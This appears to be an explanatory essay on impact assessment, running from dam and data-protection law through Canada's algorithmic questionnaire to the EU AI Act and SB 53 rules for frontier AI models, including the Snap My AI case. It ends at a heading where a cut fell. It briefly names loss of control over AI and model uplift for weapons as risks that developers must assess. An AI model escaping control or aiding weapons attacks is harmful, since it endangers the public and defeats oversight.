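# Impact assessment of general-purpose and frontier AI models before release

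## What an impact assessment is and what it presupposes

An impact assessment is a structured prediction of the harms that a project may cause. The project's proposer writes it before starting and includes measures to reduce those harms. Governments first required such assessments for dams, roads and other large works, then for risky uses of personal data, and more recently for some automated systems in public offices. People have only recently begun to ask whether the method also works for AI models that have no single purpose.

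General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are AI models that are not built for a single task and that others can adapt to many uses. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so a model can lose the label as better ones appear. The developer is the organisation that trains a model, and the deployer is the one that puts it to a particular use, such as a bank that builds a customer-service assistant on another company's model. One company can be both.

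### Dams and personal data

The first impact assessments were environmental. They go back to the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in 1969 and President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. Under NEPA, a federal agency must write a detailed statement before it takes any major action that would significantly affect the environment. Granting a permit can count as such an action, so the requirement also applies to many private projects.

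When a dam is proposed, for example, the agency first describes its location, height and purpose. It then sets out alternatives, such as a smaller dam, another site or no dam at all, because a predicted harm means little without something to compare it with. For each alternative, it predicts the effects on fish, water quality and the people who live in the valley. It publishes a draft, takes comments from other agencies and the public, and answers them in a final statement before it decides. Much of this sequence comes from 1978 regulations that the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew in 2025. Agencies now follow their own procedures, and some have made the round of comments on a draft optional. The Act still requires the statement, and in 2023 Congress amended the Act to specify that the effects to predict are the "reasonably foreseeable" ones.

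NEPA does not forbid harmful projects. In a 1989 case about a ski resort in a national forest, the Supreme Court said the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". But opponents can sue over a missing or careless statement, and much of the Act's force has come from these lawsuits.

European data protection law adapted the method to a less public setting. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The duty falls on the controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Article 35(7) sets a minimum of four elements:

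- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes;
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
- an assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of the people whose data it is;
- the measures that the controller plans to take against those risks, including safeguards and security.

The necessity test serves roughly the same purpose as comparing alternatives in an assessment of a dam. A shop that wants to use face recognition to catch thieves, for example, has to explain why ordinary cameras would not be enough. The controller need not publish the result, and it must seek the views of the people affected only "where appropriate". But if the risk remains high despite measures to reduce it, Article 36 of the GDPR requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before processing begins, and the authority can forbid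 the processing. A November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR addresses what counts as high risk and which kinds of processing need a DPIA.

### Canada's questionnaire

Extending this kind of assessment to AI was a small step, because a government office that automates a decision, much like one that builds a road, has one project and knows roughly whom it will affect. In 2018 Noel Corriveau, a government lawyer, proposed in *The Government of Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment* that Canada assess its automated systems in this way. Corriveau was worried about trust, and cited a poll in which only 30% of Canadians accepted the use of algorithms to decide who gets support such as employment insurance.

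Canada requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists résumé screening and recommendations on benefit applications among the covered uses, and a system is covered even if an officer makes the final decision. Coverage depends far more on how a system is used than on its technology. An AI summary of a client's file is covered if an officer relies on it to decide whether the client is eligible for a programme, but an AI summary of a news article for colleagues is not.

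As of May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Each answer carries points. The risk questions can add up to 169: 55 for the data, 52 for impacts on people and ecosystems, and the remaining 62 for the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. The mitigation questions can add up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points takes 15% off its risk score; a department just below that line takes off nothing. The final score, as a share of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attaches duties to each, of which these are a selection from the text of April 2023:

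| Level | Score | Outside expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I (little to no impact) | 0–25% | None | System may decide alone | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | System may decide alone | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | Deputy head of the department |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human | Treasury Board |

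The lower levels may carry more duties today. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, would have required notice to clients, staff training and a senior official's approval even at Level I. The government later updated the directive, and the *Policy Summer Reading List* from IAB Canada, an advertising trade body, described the update as setting "rigorous standards".

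A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live. It publishes the second version and revises it when the system's functions or scope change. If a department does not know the answer to a question, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells it to pick the option with the lowest score, so missing knowledge lowers the risk rating. This does limited damage when a department knows its own system well, but could do much more when a system's uses are unknown.

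### A worked case: scoring job interviews

The Secretariat completed an earlier version of the questionnaire for one of its own projects, a pilot of Knockri, a commercial product that scores recorded job interviews. It planned to use Knockri on about 350 candidates for administrative and executive posts. The assessment has been available on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* since February 2024.

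The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* explains how Knockri scores candidates' spoken answers. Knockri transcribes each answer, picks out the work-related behaviours the candidate mentions, and compares them with a list for that question. A candidate who mentions six of the ten behaviours on a list scores 60% on that question, and the overall score is the average across questions.

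The Secretariat's answers added up to 33 risk points. It answered that the candidates were not particularly vulnerable, that the stakes were not very high and that the system would not create barriers for people with disabilities. Those answers added no points. The algorithm is a trade secret, which added three points. The Secretariat rated the effects on candidates' rights, on their equality and dignity, on their health and on their economic interests as "little to no impact", which added one point each. A connection to other IT systems added four points, as many as those four effects combined, and questions about data accounted for 16 of the 33 points. The mitigation answers scored high enough for a 15% deduction, which reduced the total to 28 and placed the system in Level I.

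At that level, the directive required little beyond a published explanation of how the system works in general. It did not require an outside expert, notice to candidates, or human involvement in the decision. The Secretariat planned to go further by having a human resources adviser review every candidate and letting anyone ask for an in-person interview instead.

The Secretariat appears to have wrongly answered "no" when asked whether the system takes personal information as input. The input consists of recordings of candidates' voices, which are described as personal information in the privacy part of the same form. Another department, assessing a different system with the same version of the questionnaire, received six points for answering "yes" to that question and a follow-up. Six more points would probably have left the interview software in Level I, but the error affects what a reader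 can learn from the form.

### Impacts and harms

The reasoning behind the economic score is more troubling than the slip. The Secretariat argued that the choice of selection procedure doesn't change the number of job openings. Candidates as a group therefore lose no jobs, but an individual candidate can still miss out on one because the software misread what they said.

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) studied the history of impact assessment in other fields and concluded that an "impact" is a construct that an institution defines so that it has something to evaluate and act on. They warn that organisations may settle on metrics that make sense internally but are too far removed from the harms people experience. *Assembling Accountability*, a longer Data & Society report by Moss and others, gives a hiring example in which the impact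 is a difference in error rates between men and women, and the harm is unfair exclusion from the job. The report adds that a system can do harm while working exactly as its designers intended. Face recognition that never made a mistake could still frighten people away from a demonstration, and no measure of accuracy would detect that.

A second Canadian case shows the drift more plainly. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* cover a model that sorts recalculations of existing Employment Insurance claims. About 300,000 of these arise each year. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the department can close the "no change" cases and send the rest to officers. On economic interests, the department reported that the model identifies "no change" claims correctly 90% of the time. It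 also named the worst outcome, which is that a claimant is owed more money but the model files the claim under "no change". It then chose "little to no impact", and the system was rated Level I with a score of 30. In Metcalf and colleagues' sense, the 90% is an impact and the underpaid claimant is the harm. Officers check some closed cases at random and recalculate a claim if the claimant asks, but claimants have to suspect an error first.

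The two forms illustrate the drift but can't show how common it is, and Metcalf and colleagues' argument is historical and conceptual. Not every system is rated at the bottom of the scale. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* rated an AI assistant that works on a backlog of pay cases at Level II. Data & Society still calls impact assessment a promising model, because it connects an account of what a system does to the question of who must put things right. It advises identifying the harms first and only then deciding what to measure, with the people affected taking part, which is easiest when everyone knows what the system is for.

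### Five things the method takes for granted

Assessing the dam, the shop's cameras or the interview software depends on the same five conditions: a defined project, an author who knows the project, identifiable people affected, a decision that is still open, and a body that can act on the result. No statute lists these conditions, but they follow from what each step of an assessment requires someone to do. A condition may be met only partly. For example, road planners do not know who will drive on a new road in thirty years, but they can work from traffic estimates.

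A project needs a defined scope before anyone can describe it or compare it with an alternative. A dam is defined by its site and height, and the interview software by the posts it is used for, its list of questions and its place in the hiring process. Under Canada's rules, a department that extends an existing system to a new kind of client or a new service must treat the result as a new system and assess it again.

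The author also has to know what lies inside those edges, and in the interview pilot that knowledge was already split. The Secretariat, as deployer, knew the jobs and the candidates. Knockri, as developer, had the evidence that its software performs equally well across demographic groups, and the Secretariat relied on the company's documentation for that point. (An author who knows a project well can also choose what to leave out, which is a separate problem.)

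An impact assessment presupposes that someone can identify the groups that could be harmed, though not necessarily the individuals in them. The families in the valley, the customers on camera and the 350 candidates are all groups that an assessor can consult, warn or offer a way to appeal. Without such a group, the assessor can still list types of harm but can hardly judge how severe they would be or for whom.

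A prediction is useful only while someone can still change the project or drop it, so all three kinds of assessment come before the go-ahead. But people also know least about a project at that stage, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat acknowledges that the risks of automated decisions are hard to anticipate fully during development. Its remedy is regular review after launch, which works as long as the department can still alter or withdraw the system.

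An impact assessment also presupposes someone with the power to act on its findings. Under NEPA that is the agency itself, subject to review by the courts. Under the GDPR it is the data protection authority, at least for the cases that reach it. In Canada it is the deputy head or the Treasury Board for systems at Levels III and IV. The 2023 directive required no approval for the interview software, which was at Level I.

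## Assessing a model before its uses are known

The developer of a general-purpose model can describe the model at release but not how each customer will use it, which could be to screen tenants, write bedtime stories or look for flaws in a hospital's software. The case against assessing such a model has three premises: assessors find harm by tracing a described use to the people it affects, a general-purpose model has no such use at release, and testing the model alone cannot substitute for studying its use in context.

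A common formula for risk helps to locate the trouble:

risk = sum over uses of P(use) × P(harm given use) × severity

Here P(use) is the probability that someone puts the model to a certain use within some period, such as a year. P(harm given use) is the probability that this use does harm, and severity is how bad the harm would be. For Canada's interview software, the sum has a single term, and P(use) is 1 because the department has already chosen the use, but nobody can list the terms for a general-purpose model.

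### From a use to the people affected

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) give the fullest statement of the argument in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They start with systems built for one task, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay. Such systems raise similar worries about fairness and transparency whether they score borrowers, tenants or job applicants, so regulators can ask similar questions about all of them. The uses of a general-purpose model have much less in common. The concern is suitability for children when it writes children's stories, client confidentiality when it drafts legal documents, and security flaws when it writes code. A rule for the model as a whole has to leave out these details. Wang and colleagues call such rules broad in scope but shallow in substance, because they are left with mostly technical matters, such as the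 amount of computing power used in training.

Environmental law addresses part of this problem by allowing agencies to assess a whole programme before individual sites. In 2012, for example, the US government assessed solar power on public land across six south-western states, chose 17 zones for development and ruled out other areas. Each solar farm still needed its own narrower assessment. Since 2023, NEPA has expressly let agencies rely on a programme-level assessment for five years without reviewing it, unless something substantial changes. The GDPR similarly allows one DPIA to cover a set of similar operations with similar high risks. Under European regulators' guidance, a software maker may also prepare an assessment for its customers to draw on, though each customer must still do its own.

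On this pattern, the developer would assess the model and each deployer would assess its own use. But in the solar programme, only the sites were undecided. The government already knew what a solar farm was and how it would affect a desert. The GDPR's shortcut covers only similar operations, and a model may be used for tasks as different as writing bedtime stories and screening tenants. The pattern also depends on deployers doing the later assessments. A solar farm on public land cannot go ahead without a permit, but a small firm can add a chatbot to its website in an afternoon.

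### What a developer knows at release

The developer of a single-task system usually knows its final use and often works with the customer. Wang and colleagues argue that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its uses. They compare this developer to a telephone maker, who is not legally responsible for crimes people organise by phone.

In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) tested existing forms on this problem with 38 students at a US university. The students all read about the same AI model, which could power a realistic video-chat agent. In one version of the scenario, users could choose what kind of agent to talk to. In the other, the company was building a product to hold first interviews with job candidates. Teams of three or four had one 80-minute class to fill in Canada's questionnaire, a Microsoft form or a form from the US CIO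 Council, a body of federal technology officials. Each student played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the users.

Students assessing the general-purpose chatbot found parts of all three forms that did not seem to apply. They complained most about Canada's, which has a section on the system's end use. One wrote that the form seemed meant for someone "both creating a model and applying it to a given application domain". Another said problems would vary so much between industries that the form could not cover them.

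The forms still worked as checklists. Only the US form had a question about children, and several students who used it then raised the general-purpose chatbot's effect on children. Across both forms, half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for their product, and average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a scale where 5 meant "very concerned".

Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests. They also had no group discuss the product without a form, so discussion alone may account for some of the change. Students had only a paragraph of information about their product, which caused problems unrelated to generality. The complaints about end use are more informative than the averages because they follow from how the forms are built.

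Developers know more about how a new model will be used than they did in 2023, because most new models replace an older one whose use they can study. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 study by OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming, covered about 1.5 million conversations. Nearly 80% of use was for practical guidance, information or writing. Programming made up 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%. By July 2025 users were sending about 18 billion messages a week, of which that 1.9% is about 340 million. Developers should therefore expect people to use a new model for personal advice.

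In the same month, Anthropic reported that coding made up 36% of the use of its Claude chatbot. The two companies sorted conversations differently, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. Both chatbots could write code and give personal advice, yet people used them quite differently, so a developer has to measure use rather than infer it from ability. Measurement also misses some uses. OpenAI's study covered consumer accounts but not the businesses that build products on its models. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make the model run, may see almost nothing of what people do with it. Past use is also a poor guide to how people will use an ability that no earlier model had.

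### Testing a model on its own

Even with perfect usage figures, a developer would need to know how often each use leads to harm. Wang and colleagues doubt that tests of the model can measure this. An evaluator can test a single-task system by comparing its predictions with known outcomes. Such a test has an obvious target and clear limits, and others can repeat it. A general-purpose model has no single task, so evaluators use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions about abilities such as reasoning. These questions often bear little resemblance to the work people give the model. Deployers also alter models with instructions or fine-tuning (further training on their own data), so the deployed model may behave differently from the one tested.

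Wang and colleagues give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers assess before release whether a model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm". They object that such an assessment leaves out how users behave and how organisations build the model into their work, so regulators may look for harm in the wrong place. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, he made the related complaint that it took no account of whether a system operates in a high-risk setting.

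This criticism doesn't fit SB 1047 well. The bill's "critical harms" included weapons that cause mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage. Evaluators can assess whether a model would help a novice make a nerve agent even if they don't know which banks and schools will buy the model.

Wang and colleagues partly concede the point later in the same paper. They accept rules aimed at the technology itself if rules about its uses are impractical, if the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits of the rule outweigh its costs. The risks they have in mind include AI-assisted biological weapons and loss of control over advanced AI. They also suggest a rule for a less catastrophic risk, requiring image generators to filter out fake intimate pictures of real people. Most of the harm there lies in the picture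 itself, so testing the model comes close to testing its impact.

For biological weapons, more steps separate a model's output from actual harm. An attacker needs materials, a laboratory and the skill to culture, test and spread a pathogen, and Wang and colleagues think these physical obstacles would probably remain even if AI made the knowledge easy to get. A capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, can show whether the model's instructions are good, but how much danger they add depends partly on laboratories and suppliers, which no test of the model covers.

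### From capabilities to risk thresholds

Proposals for model-level assessment, in which the developer assesses the model itself before release, concentrate on these few severe harms. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, set out an early version. The 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They wanted developers to find out which dangerous capabilities a model has or could have, and how reliably it does what its users and developer intend. Developers would run tests during training and immediately after it, and outside experts would examine the model too. The result would determine the release:

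- If severe harm is extremely unlikely, even allowing for later improvements to the model, the developer releases it without special restrictions.
- If the assessment finds no severe risk but leaves considerable doubt, the developer limits who can obtain the weights and monitors the model closely, perhaps for 12 months.
- If some uses are dangerous and others are safe, the developer adds safeguards against the dangerous ones, such as checks on customers' identities.
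- If the risk is severe and the developer cannot confidently reduce it, the model stays unreleased.

Anderljung and colleagues consider a capability dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk above what it would be without that access. They offer no way to calculate the increase.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes three kinds of threshold. The most direct is a risk threshold, which limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide someone through making a biological weapon, at which the developer must add safeguards. A compute threshold is based on the computing power used in training. Compute is easy to measure but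 only loosely related to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" describes risk thresholds as the most principled kind of limit, but argues that risk estimates for AI are still too unreliable to base a release decision on, partly because there are few past incidents to learn from. It recommends that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map the steps from a model's abilities to the harm and find the level of ability at which the risk would become too high. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on when deciding about a release.

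Koessler and colleagues also reply to the objection that a general-purpose technology has countless unforeseeable effects. They say that regulators can specify which effects count, and that thresholds make most sense for single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no downstream developer could be held responsible. Narrowing the effects this way removes most of the terms from the sum, but the remaining terms still include P(use).

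An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on it. Suppose a company accepts at most one additional expected death a year from attacks with a certain toxin. A successful attack would kill 1,000 people. In trials, the model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 4%, an "uplift" of 3 percentage points. The company believes there is a 2% chance each year that a group with the necessary laboratory makes an attempt, that the group would have tried anyway, and that it will use the model. Then:

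added risk = 0.02 × 0.03 × 1,000 = 0.6 expected deaths a year

The company can release the model. If the chance of an attempt is really 5%, the result is 1.5 and the company cannot, although the test results and the threshold are the same. Converting the risk threshold into a capability threshold doesn't help, because the permitted uplift also depends on the chance of an attempt:

| Assumed chance of an attempt in a year (invented) | Added expected deaths a year | Highest uplift the company could allow |
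| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.6 | 5 percentage points |
| 5% | 1.5 | 2 percentage points |
| 100% | 30 | 0.1 percentage points |

The last row is for a company that would rather not guess how likely an attempt is, and so treats one as certain. This is also an assumption about use, and it would probably lead the company to withhold many models that are useful in chemistry. A company that sets a capability threshold by expert judgement also makes an assumption about use, but doesn't write it down.

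The baseline is also open to dispute. A company could compare its model with a world without AI, or with one in which its competitors' models are already available. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

### What the law requires now

The EU has made model-level assessment a legal duty. Article 55 of its AI Act, headed *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, applies to the most capable models. As the law firm Steptoe explains, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can designate others. The developer must:

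- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks from the model's use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them;
- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks.

The Act defines systemic risk broadly, to include "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, much like the effects a US agency must predict for a dam.

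Most of the detail is in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The European Commission calls the Code a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared. A developer that does not follow it has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying, and Meta chose not to sign in 2025. A developer that does follow it goes through these steps:

1. It identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. The developer also looks for others and writes scenarios of how each could come about.
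2. It analyses each risk, using tests of the model together with outside evidence such as incident data and forecasts, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. Independent evaluators normally take part, with exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator.
3. It compares the results with limits that it has set itself. For the compulsory risks these are mainly levels of capability, with a safety margin. It goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable.
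4. It adds safeguards and security measures, and assesses the model again if the risk was too high.
5. It sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally before release. The report describes how the developer expects people to use the model.

This is close to the approach Koessler and colleagues recommended, in which the decision is based on capability levels informed by risk estimates. The risks that must be assessed are much narrower than the Act's definition of systemic risk, and a model's capabilities are a fairly good guide to all of them except manipulation.

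Deployers have a separate duty under Article 27, *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe the process they will use it in, how long and how often they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect and what specific harms those groups face. They must also describe human oversight and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. A deployer can know all of this, but a model's developer usually cannot. The deployer may rely on an assessment that the system's provider has already made, which makes the arrangement somewhat like that of a solar programme and its individual farms.

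Many uses fall under neither duty. When someone asks a general chatbot for advice about a divorce, Article 27 does not apply, and marital advice is not among the risks that the Code requires developers to assess. The GDPR may still require a DPIA, such as the one Snap wrote for its chatbot, but a DPIA covers how the company handles personal data.

As of December 2026, only the developer's duty applies. Article 55 took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty began. Article 27 was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed that part of the Act to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The amendment, available on EUR-Lex, also lets deployers reuse parts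 of a DPIA. Until December 2027, the AI Act requires only the developer to predict harm, and although the developer knows the model best, it has the least information about how the model will be used.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its assessment duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they define and test for dangerous levels of capability. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish its intended uses and a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using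 their models internally. SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk, so each developer chooses its own thresholds and the assumptions about use that go into them.

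## Whether assessments written by developers change anything

A developer that sets its own thresholds usually also judges whether its model meets them. Critics say these self-assessments are performative, meaning that no finding would have changed the decision to release. They separately object that the developer has a conflict of interest, because it holds the evidence and gains from a favourable result.

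An assessment can have either fault without the other. A safety team might write an honest report that executives never read, or executives might rely on a report whose author left out the worst test results. Fixing one fault can make the other worse. If a law makes release depend on the findings, the assessment is no longer performative, but its author has more reason to make the findings look favorable.

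Outsiders can rarely tell whether an assessment was done for show, because that depends on what the company would have done if the findings had been different. When an assessment finds little risk and the company releases the model, outsiders learn almost nothing, since a company that ignores its assessments would have released it too. They learn more when an assessment finds something serious before release, but few of these cases become public.

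### Why regulators depend on the company

Selbst (2021) argues in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that impact assessment is most useful when a project's effects are unknown and hard to measure, the people who could estimate them have too little reason to do so, and the public has no other way to get the information. AI meets all three conditions. But a regulator then needs the company's knowledge to make the assessment work, which gives the company discretion over what to examine and how to describe it.

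A developer's duty to assess its model conflicts with its interest in making a profit and avoiding liability, since a written record of a serious risk could help someone sue later. The easiest way to comply is to answer every question with something true and harmless and continue with the product.

Selbst argues that an impact assessment should make developers think about harm while they can still change the design, and should produce documents that policymakers can learn from. He expects company incentives to undermine the first aim, at least in the short term, but still supports requiring assessments because of the documents. These can be useful even if companies comply only partly, and the habit of writing them may slowly make the industry more accountable.

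### What companies report and omit

How useful the documents are depends on what companies put in them. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI’s Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 183 sources that appeared later, most of them by outsiders. They looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of the people who prepare data and moderate content. They scored each topic from 0 to 3:

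- 0 if the source reports no evaluation;
- 1 for a vague remark, such as that the developer checks for the problem;
- 2 for concrete results with little about the method;
- 3 for enough detail to understand the results in context.

Developers' reports scored 0.72 on average, against 2.62 for outside evaluations. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for papers that evaluate a given topic, and such papers nearly always have something to report on it, whereas a release report scores zero for every topic it skips. But 0.72 is low even without the comparison, because it means the average report contains less than a vague remark per topic.

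Only about 12% of the release reports covered data and moderation labour. The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Those quarters include only 4 and 11 models, so the mix of developers affects the averages. Comparisons between models from the same company are more reliable, and they also show a decline, though not in every category. Meta's bias score fell from 3 for Llama 2 in 2023 to 1 for Llama 4 in 2025, but its score for environmental costs stayed at 3. Google's bias score fell from 3 for PaLM 2 to 1 for Gemini 2.5, but its privacy score stayed at 3.

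The researchers also interviewed people at companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that developers run these evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another attributed the lack of environmental reporting to the fact that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Several said that good methods for measuring social impact do not exist yet, so some gaps would remain even if every company were candid. The interviews were few and the researchers do not present them as representative, but the fall in environmental reporting fits commercial motives better than a lack of methods, since developers had reported this information before.

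Outsiders can test a released model for bias, but they depend on the developer to tell them how many people labelled its training data and in which countries, where the data came from, and how much computing power training took. Reuel and colleagues found almost no outside research on data and moderation labour.

Their study is much more relevant to the conflict of interest than to the charge that assessments are performative. They recorded whether a report covered a topic, but did not check whether the report's findings were sound or had changed a release. They also left out subjects that model-level assessments concentrate on, such as biological weapons.

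*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. Companies tend to publish the results of tests for capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a good score reflects ability or memorized answers. The most opaque topics included how people use the companies' main models after release and what effects this has. OpenAI and Anthropic can't easily blame a lack of data, since their own usage studies were fairly detailed.

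Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the Index's organisers made several indicators stricter. Some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to write a report for the Index fell from 74% to 30%.

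### Snap's five assessments

In one case, a regulator published enough for outsiders to follow a self-report from draft to draft. Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023 and launched My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, the next month. Snap was a deployer, so its DPIA covered one product and not OpenAI's model. But users can ask My AI about almost anything, so Snap had some of the same difficulty in predicting use. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the sequence:

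| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 24 February 2023 | Snap writes its first DPIA for My AI |
| 27 February | Snap launches My AI for paying subscribers |
| 13 April | Snap writes a second version |
| 19 April | Snap opens My AI to all UK users |
| 19 May | After Snap declines an informal request for the DPIA, the ICO formally demands every version; Snap's third version has the same date |
| 26 May to 5 June | Snap writes a fourth version and hands over all four, some at first with redactions |
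| 6 October | The ICO issues a preliminary enforcement notice |
| 22 November | Snap submits a fifth version |
| 21 May 2024 | The ICO finds that the fifth version complies with the law |

Snap declined the informal request and called the DPIA a "live document" that it was still updating. It offered instead to answer a list of questions about generative AI from the ICO's blog.

In the four early versions, Snap rated most risks in single words and gave no reasons for the ratings. It noted that every risk was worse for users aged 13 to 17, yet neither of the versions it wrote before the two launches included a measure specifically for that group. Between the launches, about 35% of My AI's daily users in the UK were in that age group. In October 2023 the ICO described "a worrying failure" to assess the risks to children and other users before launch, but stressed that this finding was provisional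 (*UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap*, 2023).

All four versions also recorded that the risk to teenagers remained "high" after safeguards, and marked it as "accepted". Article 36 required Snap to consult the ICO before launch if the risk was rated that high, and Snap had not done so. Snap replied that the entry was a mistake. A senior executive said that the company had settled on "medium" at meetings in the three days up to 24 February, and that staff then copied the wrong rating from one version to the next. The ICO accepted this explanation, but noted that such an important error had survived four versions of a process Snap had described as careful and rigorous.

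This is one of the informative cases because the assessment contained a serious finding before the launch. If "high" was Snap's real view, Snap launched anyway. If it was an error, as the ICO concluded, nobody who approved the launch read the assessment closely enough to notice that its most serious entry was wrong. Either way, the assessment seems to have had little influence on the decision. The meetings may have had more, and Snap told the ICO that it kept more detailed risk assessments in other internal files.

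The outcome offers critics more support. Snap produced an adequate assessment almost nine months after launch, when millions of people could already use the chatbot. The ICO never ordered Snap to withdraw the chatbot and closed the case without a penalty. Its decision covers the DPIA as it stood in November 2023 and does not finally rule on whether Snap broke the law by launching with earlier versions of the DPIA.

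The case also shows how a legal duty can improve an assessment. Because the law required a DPIA, the ICO could demand one and hold it to a standard. In its preliminary notice, the ICO threatened to stop Snap from processing UK users' data for My AI until the company produced an adequate DPIA. In the November version, Snap explained its ratings, listed safeguards it had considered and rejected, and discussed the risks to teenagers separately.

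Snap also changed the product. During 2023, it had moved a warning against sharing sensitive information from the chatbot's opening notice to a support page, without explaining why in its DPIA. It revised the notice that December, and by February 2024 parents could switch off My AI on a teenager's account. The ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) called the investigation a "warning shot for industry".

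Even the approved version of Snap's assessment may be wrong about the risks. Snap concluded that people would, if anything, be more cautious with My AI than with an ordinary search engine. The ICO accepted that Snap had considered the question but declined to judge whether its answer was right. Under English case law, a DPIA fails if its author worked from a demonstrably false basis or did a clearly inadequate job, but a company can comply with the law and still misjudge the risks.

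In *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs*, one lesson that Boardman, a data protection lawyer, drew for other companies was that longer assessments are better. Boardman suggested that language models could improve the quality of these assessments and cut their cost. They probably could, but the ICO took the added detail in Snap's assessment as evidence that Snap had thought about the risks, and detail is weaker evidence of thought when a model can supply it on request.

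Boardman also advised companies to check automatically for any DPIA that records a high remaining risk, in case the entry is a mistake. Such a check would have caught Snap's error, but a less scrupulous company could also use it to change an accurate "high" to "medium". It would have a motive to do so, because the word "high" led the ICO to suspect a breach of Article 36, and a company that had written "medium" from the start would have avoided that part of the investigation.

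### When findings stopped a release

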